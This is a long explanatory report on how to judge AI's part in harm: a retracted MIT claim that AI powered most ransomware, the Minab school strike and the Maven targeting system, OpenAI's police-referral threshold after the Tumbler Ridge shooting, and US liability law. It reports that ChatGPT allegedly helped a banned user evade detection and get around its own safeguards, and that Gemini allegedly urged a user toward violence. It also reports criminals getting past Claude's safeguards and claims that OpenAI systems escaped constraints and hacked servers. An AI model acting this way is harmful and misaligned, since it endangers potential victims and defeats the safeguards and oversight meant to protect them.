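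The four gangs with CISA advisories account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the total attributed to AI. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of those advisories mentions AI. A prediction about 2025 can't show that Akira used AI in 2024. Judging by the titles, only the FunkSec source is about a gang that was already using AI, and FunkSec carried out 2.6 percent of the attacks.

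The total is also wrong, or at least mislabelled. The paper calls the 2,811 attacks "total recorded ransomware events", but a later table lists ten gangs whose 2024 attacks add up to the same number. The headline figure therefore seems to be eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten gangs, not of all recorded attacks. The later table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100 percent.

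Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who later also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said he monitored many of these gangs and that the paper had no evidence they used AI. He also objected to its claim that a gang called REvil set its ransom demands with AI, because the claim appeared in none of the cited sources and REvil was active before the boom in generative AI. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. Both spread by themselves, but computer worms have done that without AI since the 1980s.

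By October 31, 2025, MIT had taken the paper offline. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that a note in its place said the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more and that "we should find a way to measure it", which is a much weaker claim than a percentage with two decimal places.

In September, more than six months after the figure became public, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83 percent of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The original paper's wording was that the attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the gangs but not how they carried out any given attack.

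Nobody has established the true share. Gooding cites reports by the EU's cybersecurity agency and Verizon, which found AI-written phishing emails but no sign that AI was running ransomware attacks on this scale. These reports are good evidence against the 80 percent figure but weaker evidence that gangs rarely used AI, because responders usually can't see what an attacker asked a chatbot while preparing.

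### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children, and other counts go up to about 175. People suspected AI early because the US military was using the Maven Smart System, which helped it and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

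Palantir, a data analytics company, built Maven. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the program combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. Language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

Reports differ on Claude's role in selecting targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder says that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot like Claude apparently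 played no decisive part.

The explanations changed as more people talked to reporters. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the site, a Revolutionary Guard compound, had probably been on a US target list compiled over decades, and that nobody had noticed the school's new walls and separate entrance. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting software contained alerts. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military's systems weren't connected and the note went unread.

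Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. It described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed reliance on Maven, outdated intelligence, and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts could all be true. Analysts could have put the compound on the list long ago, Maven could have recommended it from the list, and officers could have approved it without looking at newer images. In that case Maven passed on a human mistake, and the military might have hit the school even without Maven. But Maven could still have contributed to the strike by producing targets faster than anyone could check them. To judge that, an investigator would need to know when the site went on the list,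 what Maven showed about it, whether anyone asked Claude about it and how long the last reviewer spent on it.

*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike. That may well be true, because a military has good reason to keep its targeting records from a supplier. If so, even the company that made the model can't determine its role.

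The Pentagon has published no findings. In March, US Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about the strike and whether AI had a role. More than 120 House Democrats asked the same question in a letter of March 12, quoted by Air Force Times. Lawmakers demanded the results again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials meant to hold the review until after the November elections. The review was still unreleased when O'Connor wrote on November 26, three weeks after the vote.

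A UN mission counted 157 deaths from the strike and found grounds to believe that it was a war crime. But the evidence of what the AI did is in the US military's computers, so outsiders have resorted to guessing. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* argues that official silence about Maven "pretty much tells you right there that it was" involved. The Pentagon would have much the same reason to keep quiet about a purely human mistake, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

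Some sources also state claims more firmly than their evidence supports. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) gives one cause, but the article's summary lists three. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) states that Maven "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on a civilian target. An AI wrote that entry from press coverage, so it does not independently confirm what the press reported.

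Re-running a scenario later can't establish what an AI system did in the original event. In November, the evaluation company Vals AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 percent of simulated trials, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). This result is a good reason to worry about using that model for targeting, but it is weak evidence of what happened in February, when the military had an earlier model, different data and its own instructions.

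### Who gains from a claim

Security companies can sell more protection if customers fear AI. ESET called PromptLock a proof of concept in its press release but added that the threat was "very real". Gooding describes a survey sponsored by CrowdStrike, another security company, in which 38 percent of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey measured their fears, some of which presumably came from earlier marketing.

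Researchers benefit from attention too. Raz called the discovery of his team's program "a stroke of luck" and said it was widely covered because it had been presented as "in the wild". Reporters have a better story if AI is new to that kind of crime.

AI providers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their model's role in an attack. Overstating it lets a company take credit for catching a sophisticated attack and show how capable its model is, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing with GTG-1002. If people have died, the company has a strong reason to describe the model's part as small. Governments can have similar incentives. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration defended Elon Musk's data centre in court by citing the use of his company's AI, Grok, in strikes on Iran. The administration has been much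 less forthcoming about AI at Minab.

A suspect may say that a chatbot talked him into a crime in the hope of getting a lighter sentence. Investigators can test the claim by checking the chat log to see who raised the idea first. Officers who approved a bad target could also blame the software.

A claim made with any of these motives can still be true, but the motives are a reason to give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker, such as Anthropic's admission that attackers got past Claude's safeguards.

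### AI use that nobody finds

Investigators can also miss AI involvement. In the debate over the MIT paper, Beaumont said he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and others who respond to attacks agreed. But two months earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Another had used Claude Code to steal data and extort at least 17 organisations. Anthropic had the criminals' prompts, which responders normally don't have.

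PromptLock used a local model, so no provider had its prompts. Raz said no major antivirus program detected it. ESET found it because the researchers had uploaded it to a public website, which a careful criminal wouldn't do.

A count of crimes involving AI can fall far short of the true number. Suppose criminals used AI in 30 of 100 cases, and investigators check 20 of the 100 at random. About six of those 20 would involve AI. If investigators find traces in half of the six, they would report three cases out of 100, or 3 percent, when the true figure is 30 percent. Dividing by the 20 cases they checked would still give only 15 percent.

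### Checking a new claim

A reader can test most claims of AI involvement without any technical skill:

- Compare the verb in the headline with the verb in the original source. "Powered by" and "blames" often start out as "linked to" and "contributed".
- For a percentage, find out what the authors counted as one case of AI use and whether they checked each case. Then add up their table.
- Open a few of the cited sources and search for "AI". Check their dates as well, since a forecast is no evidence of what happened.
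- Ask where a malware sample came from. One from a victim's computer is evidence of an attack, while one from an upload site may be someone's experiment.
- Trace each report back to whoever saw the logs or the unreleased document. Five articles about one Bloomberg investigation are one source.
- If someone says there was no AI, ask where they looked and whether they could have seen a model running on the attacker's own machine.
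- Look again later. The correction to PromptLock took about a week, and the MIT paper stayed up for more than six months.

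## When does an AI company tell the police?

Police and reporters usually read a chat log after the crime. The provider can read it earlier, when the user may not have hurt anyone, and has to decide whether to make a referral, which is a report to the police on its own initiative. A provider's referral threshold is the degree of danger it requires before making a referral. OpenAI's threshold became a national controversy in Canada because of an account it banned in June 2025, eight months before the account's owner carried out one of the country's worst school shootings.

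### The account OpenAI banned

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems flagged her conversations several times that June, according to Owen and Hayes in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief for two Canadian ministers. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

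*OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (TechCrunch, 2026) reports that her messages described gun violence and alarmed some staff. A group of employees debated whether to refer the case to the police. Company leaders decided that it did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, Mother Jones reported in April 2026, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company. OpenAI later said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause a family.

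The people suing OpenAI allege that its Intelligence and Investigations Team, which includes specialists in threat assessment and counterterrorism, urged the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that OpenAI's leaders refused because the chat logs would expose the company to liability. If the team did urge OpenAI to alert the police, the company overruled the employees best qualified to judge. The claim about motive is weaker, because in the passages quoted by ABC News it is the lawyers' inference and not something an employee wrote.

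Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return didn't catch it. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her previous account over violent content, and ChatGPT coached her on how to avoid detection. She kept discussing mass murder with it for months.

On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, wounded 27 other people and killed herself.

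OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days later, according to a CBC report cited by Mother Jones. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the company publicly confirmed the earlier ban the following week. OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after police released her name, and it reported that account to them too.

### The letter to Ottawa

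Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on February 24. Two days later its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) said that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the account. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. If OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to police under the new criteria. O'Leary also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve detection of banned users who return.

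It is not entirely clear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine them "several months ago", which suggests the work began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones and found Van Rootselaar's in time. In March, Solomon asked for a similar review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, to decide whether any should be referred to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The number of old cases that qualified for referral under the new criteria would be the best measure of how far the threshold had moved.

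David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" for the families. In April, Sam Altman apologised for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

### The published conversations

Mother Jones published parts of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT in September. In them, ChatGPT discussed the effects of a weapon in a classroom and explained how to get around its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press (2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and its author was still trying to get answers from the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). In November, Joveski (2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*)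 summarised a new report alleging that ChatGPT had also given advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories.

The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint on December 8, after a judge refused to keep the quotations sealed. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) describes stories that ChatGPT allegedly wrote at the shooter's request, with her as the killer. When she said she planned to attack a particular shopping mall, ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "not turning you in".

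OpenAI had answered two days earlier in a motion to dismiss the lawsuits. It said that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs, and that the complaints left out messages that undermined their case. It also said that in the full version of one quoted conversation, ChatGPT refused to engage with her and urged her "to get help immediately".

ChatGPT could have refused in that conversation and helped in others, so both sides may be quoting accurately. But the refusal also matters to whether OpenAI should have referred the user to the police. If ChatGPT's reply treated her as someone who urgently needed help, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no reason to worry about her.

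The news reports date few of the messages, but only those Van Rootselaar had written by June 2025 can show whether OpenAI misjudged her first account. The violent stories and the advice on accessories reportedly come from the months before the attack, when she was probably using her second account, so they are better evidence that OpenAI should have noticed her return.

### How referrals work now

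OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's process. Classifiers and other automated tools flag conversations that show signs of danger. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

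The wording of OpenAI's threshold for telling the police has hardly changed since June 2025. The company has changed how much evidence of a plan it needs before it considers a risk imminent, but outsiders can't see its structured criteria. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring users who might harm only themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. These users are hard to separate from those who might harm others, because many mass shooters are suicidal.

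In a Florida case, Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about a break-up and later made detailed threats to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's system flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported him to the FBI. The FBI gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff about six days before Zhou's arrest in May, according to APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

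Deputies checked that the woman was safe and found that she had kept screenshots of Zhou's threatening texts. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that Zhou pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation with no formal conviction. The texts made the case unusually strong because police didn't have to guess from the chats alone whether he meant it. The file contained only Zhou's side of the conversation with ChatGPT, which was enough to protect his former girlfriend but not to show whether ChatGPT had calmed him down or encouraged him.

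OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, a figure it published in an October 30 post without any breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that there is no earlier figure for comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria produced more referrals. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027. They would be most useful if they gave the number of accounts at each stage, the countries involved and what the police found.

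Anthropic also refers users to the police but hasn't published a threshold for doing so, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In one case, a Florida woman faces a felony charge over violent ideas she described to Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Most of the other known cases concern Anthropic itself. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) lists at least nine reports to San Francisco police this year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Users made five of the threats in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave police their identifying details, even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

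Like any employer, Anthropic may report threats against its staff, and it has good reason to be careful. But a company that reports doubtful threats against itself should be able to explain what it does about equally doubtful threats against a school.

Under its policy on government requests, Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so could prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy covers all of Google's services and doesn't set out a process for Gemini like the one OpenAI describes for ChatGPT. OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar also used Grok and other chatbots, so other companies may also have had warning signs.

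The terms of ChatGPT's corporate plans, which more than 9 million people use, also largely prevent OpenAI from seeing conversations. An industry source told Mother Jones that there is "probably no visibility" if someone on such a plan starts planning violence. A threat-assessment specialist who had handled about half a dozen cases involving chatbots said most of them concerned violence in corporate workplaces.

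### A hundred attackers among a billion users

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people, because future attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has one billion users and 100 of them will carry out an attack in the next year. Its detector catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people, so about one flagged user in 1,100 would be a future attacker.

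Sending all of these cases to the police would be useless, but the provider could feasibly review them. At ten minutes per account, 100,000 accounts would take about 17,000 hours, roughly a year's work for eight or nine people. The provider could also prioritize users whom the detector flags again on another day. The next table assumes that the detector flags 80 percent of the flagged attackers and 20 percent of the other flagged users again. It also assumes that reviewers then refer 75 percent of the attackers flagged again and, by mistake, 1 percent of the other users flagged again.

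| Stage | Future attackers | Other users | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged once | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Flagged again | 72 | 20,000 | 1 in 280 |
| Referred after human review | 54 | 200 | 1 in 5 |

One correct referral in five is enough for a police officer to take every referral seriously. But the provider has now missed 46 of the 100 attackers. Most of those 46 had been flagged at least once, and Van Rootselaar would be among them.

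A second flag is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if false alarms were random, because whatever caused a harmless user's first flag tends to cause another. A crime novelist will write about murder again next week, and so will someone with frightening thoughts that they have no wish to act on. A different kind of evidence, such as a photo of a newly bought gun or an attempt to return after a ban, should distinguish dangerous users from harmless ones much better than another flag of the same kind.

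The provider can also lower its threshold. If reviewers referred 90 percent of the remaining attackers instead of 75 percent, and 3 percent of the others instead of 1 percent, the police would receive about 65 attackers and 600 other people. That adds 11 attackers and 400 mistaken referrals, or about 36 mistakes for each extra attacker. This is clearly worth it if each mistake means an afternoon's work for an officer and an unpleasant conversation for a harmless person, but it may not be if some of the visits go badly wrong.

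Not all "other users" are false alarms, either. Police had good reason to visit Zhou, for example, even though he might never have attacked anyone.

The number of false alarms also depends heavily on whether the error rate is per user or per message. ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of them would produce 250,000 false alarms a day, too many for any review team to read carefully. A provider that announces a very low error rate should therefore say what it is a percentage of.

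### The argument over a duty to warn

The victims' families say OpenAI was negligent because it knew enough to act. They allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI could have prevented the killings (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*). The main strength of the families' argument is that nobody else could have reported these messages, since usually only the provider can see a private chat, whereas classmates and strangers can report a threatening post on social media.

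Banning a user without telling the police also looks hard to justify. OpenAI considered Van Rootselaar's chats serious enough to ban her, but the ban did not make her less dangerous. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be trying "to limit their corporate risk" and leave her to use another chatbot. The ban kept her off ChatGPT for a while, but it also meant OpenAI could not see what she was planning until she came back.

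One comparison is therapists' duty to act on serious threats, which dates from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, the California Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect the person threatened. A similar duty would fit the case of Zhou, who threatened a particular woman. It would fit Van Rootselaar's case less well if, as OpenAI says, she never mentioned the school or the victims. A therapist has also met the patient and can ask questions before breaking confidence, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text.

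Civil libertarians worry that reviewers would also report the messages of people who aren't planning attacks. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that making AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations creates its own risks, and wants more transparency instead. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often handled genuine reports badly. But he thinks AI companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

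A mistaken referral can harm the user. Officers may arrive at the home of someone who is suicidal or psychotic and has done nothing illegal, and such visits have sometimes ended with police shooting the person. The user may also get a police record because of a short story or something they wrote while upset.

Like long retention, referrals may deter people from asking for help, as APPSO suggests. If this is common, it also makes referrals less effective, because a provider can't report a threat that the user never types. Zhou's messages reached the FBI only because he wrote freely.

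The most promising compromise is to send more of the borderline cases to threat-assessment teams, which can find out more before anyone visits the user. These teams combine mental health and police expertise, and they gather information from schools, families and employers. If such a team had received the June 2025 chats, it could have learned about Van Rootselaar's history within days. OpenAI's experts advise on difficult cases, but they normally know only what a user does on ChatGPT. However, many places have no threat-assessment team, and the provider would still be passing on private chats.

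### What the law requires

American law lets providers choose whether to disclose chats in an emergency, but requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026 and has no entry for referrals over violence. Child sexual abuse material is easier to report because it is itself illegal and software can match known images automatically. Possible violence is harder because writing about a shooting is usually legal, and a reviewer has to predict what the writer will do.

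Some newer American rules deal with users in distress without involving the police. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they do this.

The European Union already has something close to a duty to warn. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must promptly inform the authorities if it learns something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the crime need only be likely, not imminent. It isn't settled whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

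Also, if a duty to report begins only when a company learns of a dangerous chat, the company can avoid that duty by never looking. OpenAI is in trouble over Tumbler Ridge partly because it did look. A good law would therefore have to require some detection as well, which worries civil libertarians.

Canada's private-sector privacy law lets companies disclose personal data in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from calling the RCMP if the company had judged the danger urgent. In the months after the shooting, politicians discussed making such calls compulsory. Eby asked the federal government for a national minimum threshold because he didn't trust AI companies to set their own (CP24). Solomon said "all options are on the table" for measures on online harms. An earlier Online Harms Act had lapsed in Parliament in January 2025, and Owen and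 Hayes urged ministers to include consumer chatbots in a revised version.

Eby's proposal would stop companies from competing to report the least. But the wording of a statutory threshold wouldn't settle how companies apply it. OpenAI reached different decisions about the same account under almost identical wording. Parliament would do more by requiring companies to publish how they apply the threshold and to let an independent body check a sample of the cases they decided not to refer. Geist could support at least the publication requirement.

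### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

The RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar. In 2023, officers went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. Police had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. They had also taken guns from the home and later returned them, although authorities say those weren't the guns she used in the attack.

This history supports both sides. Police had met her several times without preventing the attack, so one more report might have changed nothing. But a report that would be weak evidence about a stranger is much stronger about a teenager whom officers had already detained for her mental health, and from whose home they had once seized guns. OpenAI and the RCMP each had information the other lacked. According to the complaint, she had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. The town is so small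 that police would probably have identified her quickly.

Police could have questioned her, looked for grounds to take her back to hospital or asked a court for a warrant to remove any guns. Each of these could have failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a referral had an 80 percent chance of leading to a visit, that a visit had a 50 percent chance of leading to treatment or the removal of guns, and that either of these had a 50 percent chance of preventing an attack eight months later. The referral would then have had a 20 percent chance of preventing the attack. It would probably have failed, but it would still have been well worth making, because a one-in-five chance of saving eight people far outweighs the burden of a visit.

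A referral from the second account might have had a better chance, because it would have come closer to the attack and shown that she had persisted after a ban. She allegedly told ChatGPT about the ban, and an automated system could look for messages like that. On the day of the attack, she asked ChatGPT about the timing of school shootings. By then, a referral would have had to go from a classifier to a reviewer to the local police within hours at most.

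A woman in Washington State may have had a clearer warning than OpenAI did. American prosecutors have charged her with conspiracy in the attack. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the shooting and not to call the police, even after Van Rootselaar told her she had killed her own mother and half-brother.

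## How do courts and inquiries judge the AI's part?

American prosecutors could charge the woman in Washington State because she is a person who allegedly agreed to the attack, but nobody can charge or sue ChatGPT. A court can judge ChatGPT's part only through a case against OpenAI or the people who run it, and the argument is then about what they knew and what they should have done. Estimates of uplift help answer only some of these questions.

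### What counts as a cause

People who sue for negligence have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injury. To prove causation, they normally have to show that the injury probably wouldn't have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

A court's test of causation is close to the probability of necessity, but it compares what the company did with what the accusation says it should have done, rather than comparing the AI with the next-best source of help. Suppose an attacker who got answers from a chatbot had a 60 percent chance of success. If the chatbot had refused, he would have used a search engine and had a 55 percent chance. If the company had called the police, he would have had a 20 percent chance. The formula then gives an 8 percent chance that he needed the answers, and a 67 percent chance that the attack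 succeeded only because the company didn't call the police. His victims would probably lose a case about the answers, but they could win one about the failure to call.

The AI's reply must also have led to the specific injury in the lawsuit. The shotgun that Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT about apparently hurt nobody, for example, so the victims' lawyers in Florida need to connect other replies to the deaths and wounds.

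Courts often relax the usual test when two causes were each enough to do the harm. If two people each light a fire and either fire would have burned down the house, neither person escapes liability by blaming the other. The exception could apply when a chatbot and a human accomplice both gave an attacker the same information. Whether it applies is less clear when the attacker could have found the information with a search engine but never used one.

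### Foreseeability and the attacker's own choice

A company is normally liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court explained that a company can owe a duty of care because its conduct creates a foreseeable general risk, but it is liable only if the particular injury was also foreseeable. OpenAI could clearly foresee that some users would ask ChatGPT for help with violence, because it has classifiers to detect such requests. It is much harder to show that the company could have foreseen what Ikner would do.

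Whether a company could foresee an attack has little to do with uplift, which is how much its AI added to the attack. The AI can add nothing to an attack the company foresaw, or a great deal to one that nobody could have expected.

The attacker's own decision is another obstacle for victims. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a new cause that breaks the causal chain between an earlier mistake and the injury, unless the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For instance, a hotel that ignores a broken lock can be liable if a burglar attacks a guest. Victims can argue that a chatbot without adequate safeguards is like the broken lock, while OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like a library.

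The case for a break in the chain of causation is weaker if the chatbot proposed the crime. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 over a Florida man's suicide alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini pushed him to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami's airport, according to Michigan Public. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. In the published excerpts from Ikner's log, ChatGPT never proposes the shooting.

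### Failing to warn and selling a defective product

In the United States, people generally have no duty to warn others about someone else's crime. The main exception is a special relationship, such as the one between a therapist and a patient. Judges will have to decide whether an AI provider has such a relationship with its users. If it does, it could be liable for failing to warn even if its chatbot refused every request and gave the user no help.

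In a defective design claim, the victim typically has to show that the company could have used a safer design and that this would have prevented the injury. In many US states, the victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A safer ChatGPT might, for example, stop explaining guns to a user who has just asked about a shooting at his own university. Re-running tests on the model version involved in the incident could help show whether such a design was practical.

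Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother brought defect claims over her son's suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let those claims go ahead only where they concerned the design of the Character.AI app, not the ideas expressed in its chats.

### When help is a crime

Criminal law depends much less on whether the help made a difference. A friend who holds a ladder for a burglar is guilty even if the burglar could have climbed without it. But the friend has to know about the burglary and intend to help. An AI could therefore give an attacker substantial uplift without anyone at the company being guilty of aiding the crime.

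James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, said his prosecutors had told him they would bring murder charges "if it was a person on the other end of that screen". But a person who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty of aiding murder only if they knew what he planned, and that would be the hardest part to prove. Since ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors need to show that someone who works for OpenAI had the required state of mind, and nothing published so far suggests that any employee read Ikner's messages before the shooting.

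Uthmeier has said he will look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last of these is normally a question of negligence. He also said people should be held accountable if they knew such events might happen and put profit first. But knowing that some customer may commit a crime is far from intending to help him. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies hadn't aided a terrorist attack merely by providing their usual services to the group behind it. OpenAI's position is somewhat weaker than Twitter's because ChatGPT writes an answer for each user, but prosecutors would still need to prove intent.

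Florida prosecutors could instead consider manslaughter by culpable negligence, which doesn't require any wish to help the killer. But they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant showed reckless disregard for human life, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Uthmeier opened a civil inquiry in April 2026 and added a criminal investigation on April 21. He acknowledged that he was in uncharted territory and didn't know whether OpenAI was criminally liable. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats of harm and on cooperation with the police, going back to March 2024, when Ikner's chat log begins. These records could show what OpenAI told its staff to do, but not how the chatbot's replies affected Ikner.

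Florida sued OpenAI that summer. On September 28 it asked a state court for an emergency order, which *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) links to the earlier suit over the shooting. The state wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's view that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

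The grounds for the request go well beyond the shooting. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) describes incidents in which OpenAI's systems allegedly broke free of their constraints, hacked into other organisations' servers and got into government websites. An emergency order is meant to prevent future harm, so this evidence may be more relevant than anything ChatGPT told Ikner in 2025. The court could therefore grant the order without deciding anything about ChatGPT's part in the shooting.

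### The victims' suits and OpenAI's defence

Vandana Joshi and Elizabeth Mall, whose complaints quote Ikner's log, are suing over the shooting. So is Reese Gourley, another survivor, who filed a suit in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the victims' suits. According to Law360, it argues that it couldn't have known what Ikner planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. Both arguments are stronger against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police than against the claim that ChatGPT should have refused, because a refusal doesn't require anyone to identify a future killer or break a user's confidence.

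"Could not have known" also raises a new legal problem. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, but a model isn't an employee. If every message ChatGPT processes counted as OpenAI's knowledge, the company would legally know the contents of billions of conversations that no person had read. If none of them counted, OpenAI would again be better off not looking. A sensible middle position would be to count what the company's classifiers flagged and what a reasonable provider would have set them to flag.

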